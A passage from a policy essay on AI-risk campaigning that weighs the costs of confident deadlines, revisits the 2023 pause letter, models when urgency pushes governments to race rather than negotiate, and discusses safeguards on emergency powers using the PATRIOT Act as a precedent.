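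The more certain a campaigner sounded, the more her reputation suffers when the predicted date passes without dangerous AI. Suppose a voter thinks that a campaigner and a sceptic are equally likely to be right. The campaigner gives dangerous AI a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and the sceptic gives it 10%. If 2028 ends without it, the voter should cut her confidence in the campaigner from 50% to 10%. If the campaigner had said 40%, the voter's confidence should fall only to 40%. A campaigner who believes the chance is 40% but announces a firm date therefore has, by her own estimate, a 60% chance of losing most of her credibility.

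A deadline for an agreement can also fail by passing without one, as the end-of-2026 deadline in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is about to. The campaign's supporters will then have to explain why governments should still negotiate. This would be easier if they had said beforehand what they would recommend if the deadline was missed.

### The six-month pause of 2023

AI campaigners have set a deadline before. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories couldn't arrange this quickly. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk, and the letter eventually gathered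 more than 30,000 signatures.

The letter's opponents had incompatible reasons for rejecting it. Yann LeCun and fellow AI researcher Andrew Ng wanted to regulate products rather than hold back research. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on a well-known paper about the harms of language models objected that the letter focused on imagined future minds and neglected what companies were already doing to workers and the public. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short and wanted a worldwide halt with no end date.

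Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. In April he added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. If so, the pause would hardly have restrained the leading company, and its rivals could have kept training until they caught up with GPT-4. The six months also had no particular connection to how long safety research would take.

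No laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. But politicians began to act. Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that month. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England, and Britain set up an institute to test advanced models. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, had told the Guardian in September that the letter had made it socially acceptable to voice such worries. He may be right, though ChatGPT was already famous when the letter appeared and would have attracted politicians' attention anyway.

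Amodei's view that 2023 was too early to slow down is a good objection to the pause. It is a weaker objection to the letter's other proposals, which included shared safety protocols, independent audits and better oversight of large amounts of computing power. These take years to put in place. If governments had begun in March 2023 and needed five years, they would have finished in March 2028, around when many forecasters now expect AI to automate much of its own development.

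The letter failed, but later appeals still gained support. Employees of rival AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* three years later, and by then the companies' own agents had given them new reasons to sign. This one case suggests that new evidence can revive a cause after a demand goes unmet, though nobody knows how many officials had stopped listening in the meantime.

### Urgency as a reason to race

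A short timeline can also lead to the opposite policy. In his 2024 essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027 and concluded that the United States had to build superintelligence before China and would need a government project to do it. He agreed with many campaigners about the date, the stakes and even the danger of losing control, but he was more afraid of China.

Senior American officials reason similarly. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice-President JD Vance whether the government would pause AI if it proved dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and could end up dominating America with its AI. Bessent's faith in the American lead suggests similar reasoning. The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments have agreed on since Amodei's call in September 2026 would not slow AI down. Amodei's own plan puts coordination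 among democracies before coordination with everyone, and a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that it would first help the democracies stay ahead.

A rough calculation shows when urgency favours racing. Suppose a government has a 60% chance of winning the race, and winning is worth 100 to it. The race may also end in a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing. An agreement would prevent the catastrophe and be worth 50 to each side. But if the government tries for an agreement and fails, it loses time and its chance of winning falls to 40%.

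| Risk that the race ends in catastrophe | Value of racing now | Value if talks fail | Chance of success that makes talks worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 | 36 | None is high enough |
| 30% | 42 | 28 | 64% |
| 50% | 30 | 20 | 33% |
| 70% | 18 | 12 | 16% |

At a 30% risk, the government should negotiate only if it thinks the talks have at least a 64% chance of succeeding. An official who hears that only eighteen months remain and knows how long treaties take will probably put the chance well below that, so the warning gives him a reason to race. If he also believes that the risk is 70%, a one in six chance of success is enough to justify talks. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a campaigner who persuades governments that AI is near, but not that it is dangerous, may do harm.

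For this to work, both governments have to believe in the danger, and each has to know that the other does. Carlsmith assumes the same in an example where each of two countries prefers to go slowly as long as the other does. Joint tests of dangerous models could therefore encourage restraint more than another forecast would, because officials from both countries would see the same failures.

The atomic bomb is a warning about deadlines based on fear of a rival, because the project had enough momentum to continue after the rival had given up. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard. The letter warned that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible in the immediate future and hinted at German interest. Fear that Germany would get a bomb first motivated many of the scientists who later joined the American project, but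 Germany never came close. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he left the project, but almost all of his colleagues carried on.

### Powers taken in an emergency

Asayama and colleagues also worry that governments could use a declared emergency to justify risky technical fixes, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, or more authoritarian rule, whatever the campaigners intended. An AI emergency would offer similar opportunities. For example, a president who can halt any large training run to prevent a catastrophe could also use that power against a company that had criticised him.

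The USA PATRIOT Act shows how this can happen in a democracy. Congress passed it 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with little debate, and greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers. As a safeguard, Congress set 16 of the act's provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two, Section 215, became the legal basis for collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans, which the public learned about only through a leak in 2013. Section 215 did not lapse until 2020.

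An expiry date therefore gives little protection if officials can keep their use of a power secret until the vote on renewing it. Legislators would need regular public reports and an independent court or inspector with access to whatever stays secret. They could also limit the power itself, for example to data centres above a certain size and to questions about training. Kokotajlo's proposal to publish research while keeping customers' conversations private would help, as would the administrative process Amodei wants for decisions to block a model.

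Expiry dates keep emergency powers temporary, but they could restart the AI race if they also apply to limits on training. Legislators can avoid some of this conflict by treating the two separately. A limit on training that applies equally to every company can stay until governments agree to change it. An official's discretion to halt a particular project, seize its chips or search its offices without the usual warrant can end after a few months unless the legislature votes to renew it. Drafting such rules takes time, and legislators who wait for the emergency will probably have to vote on whatever text the government has ready.
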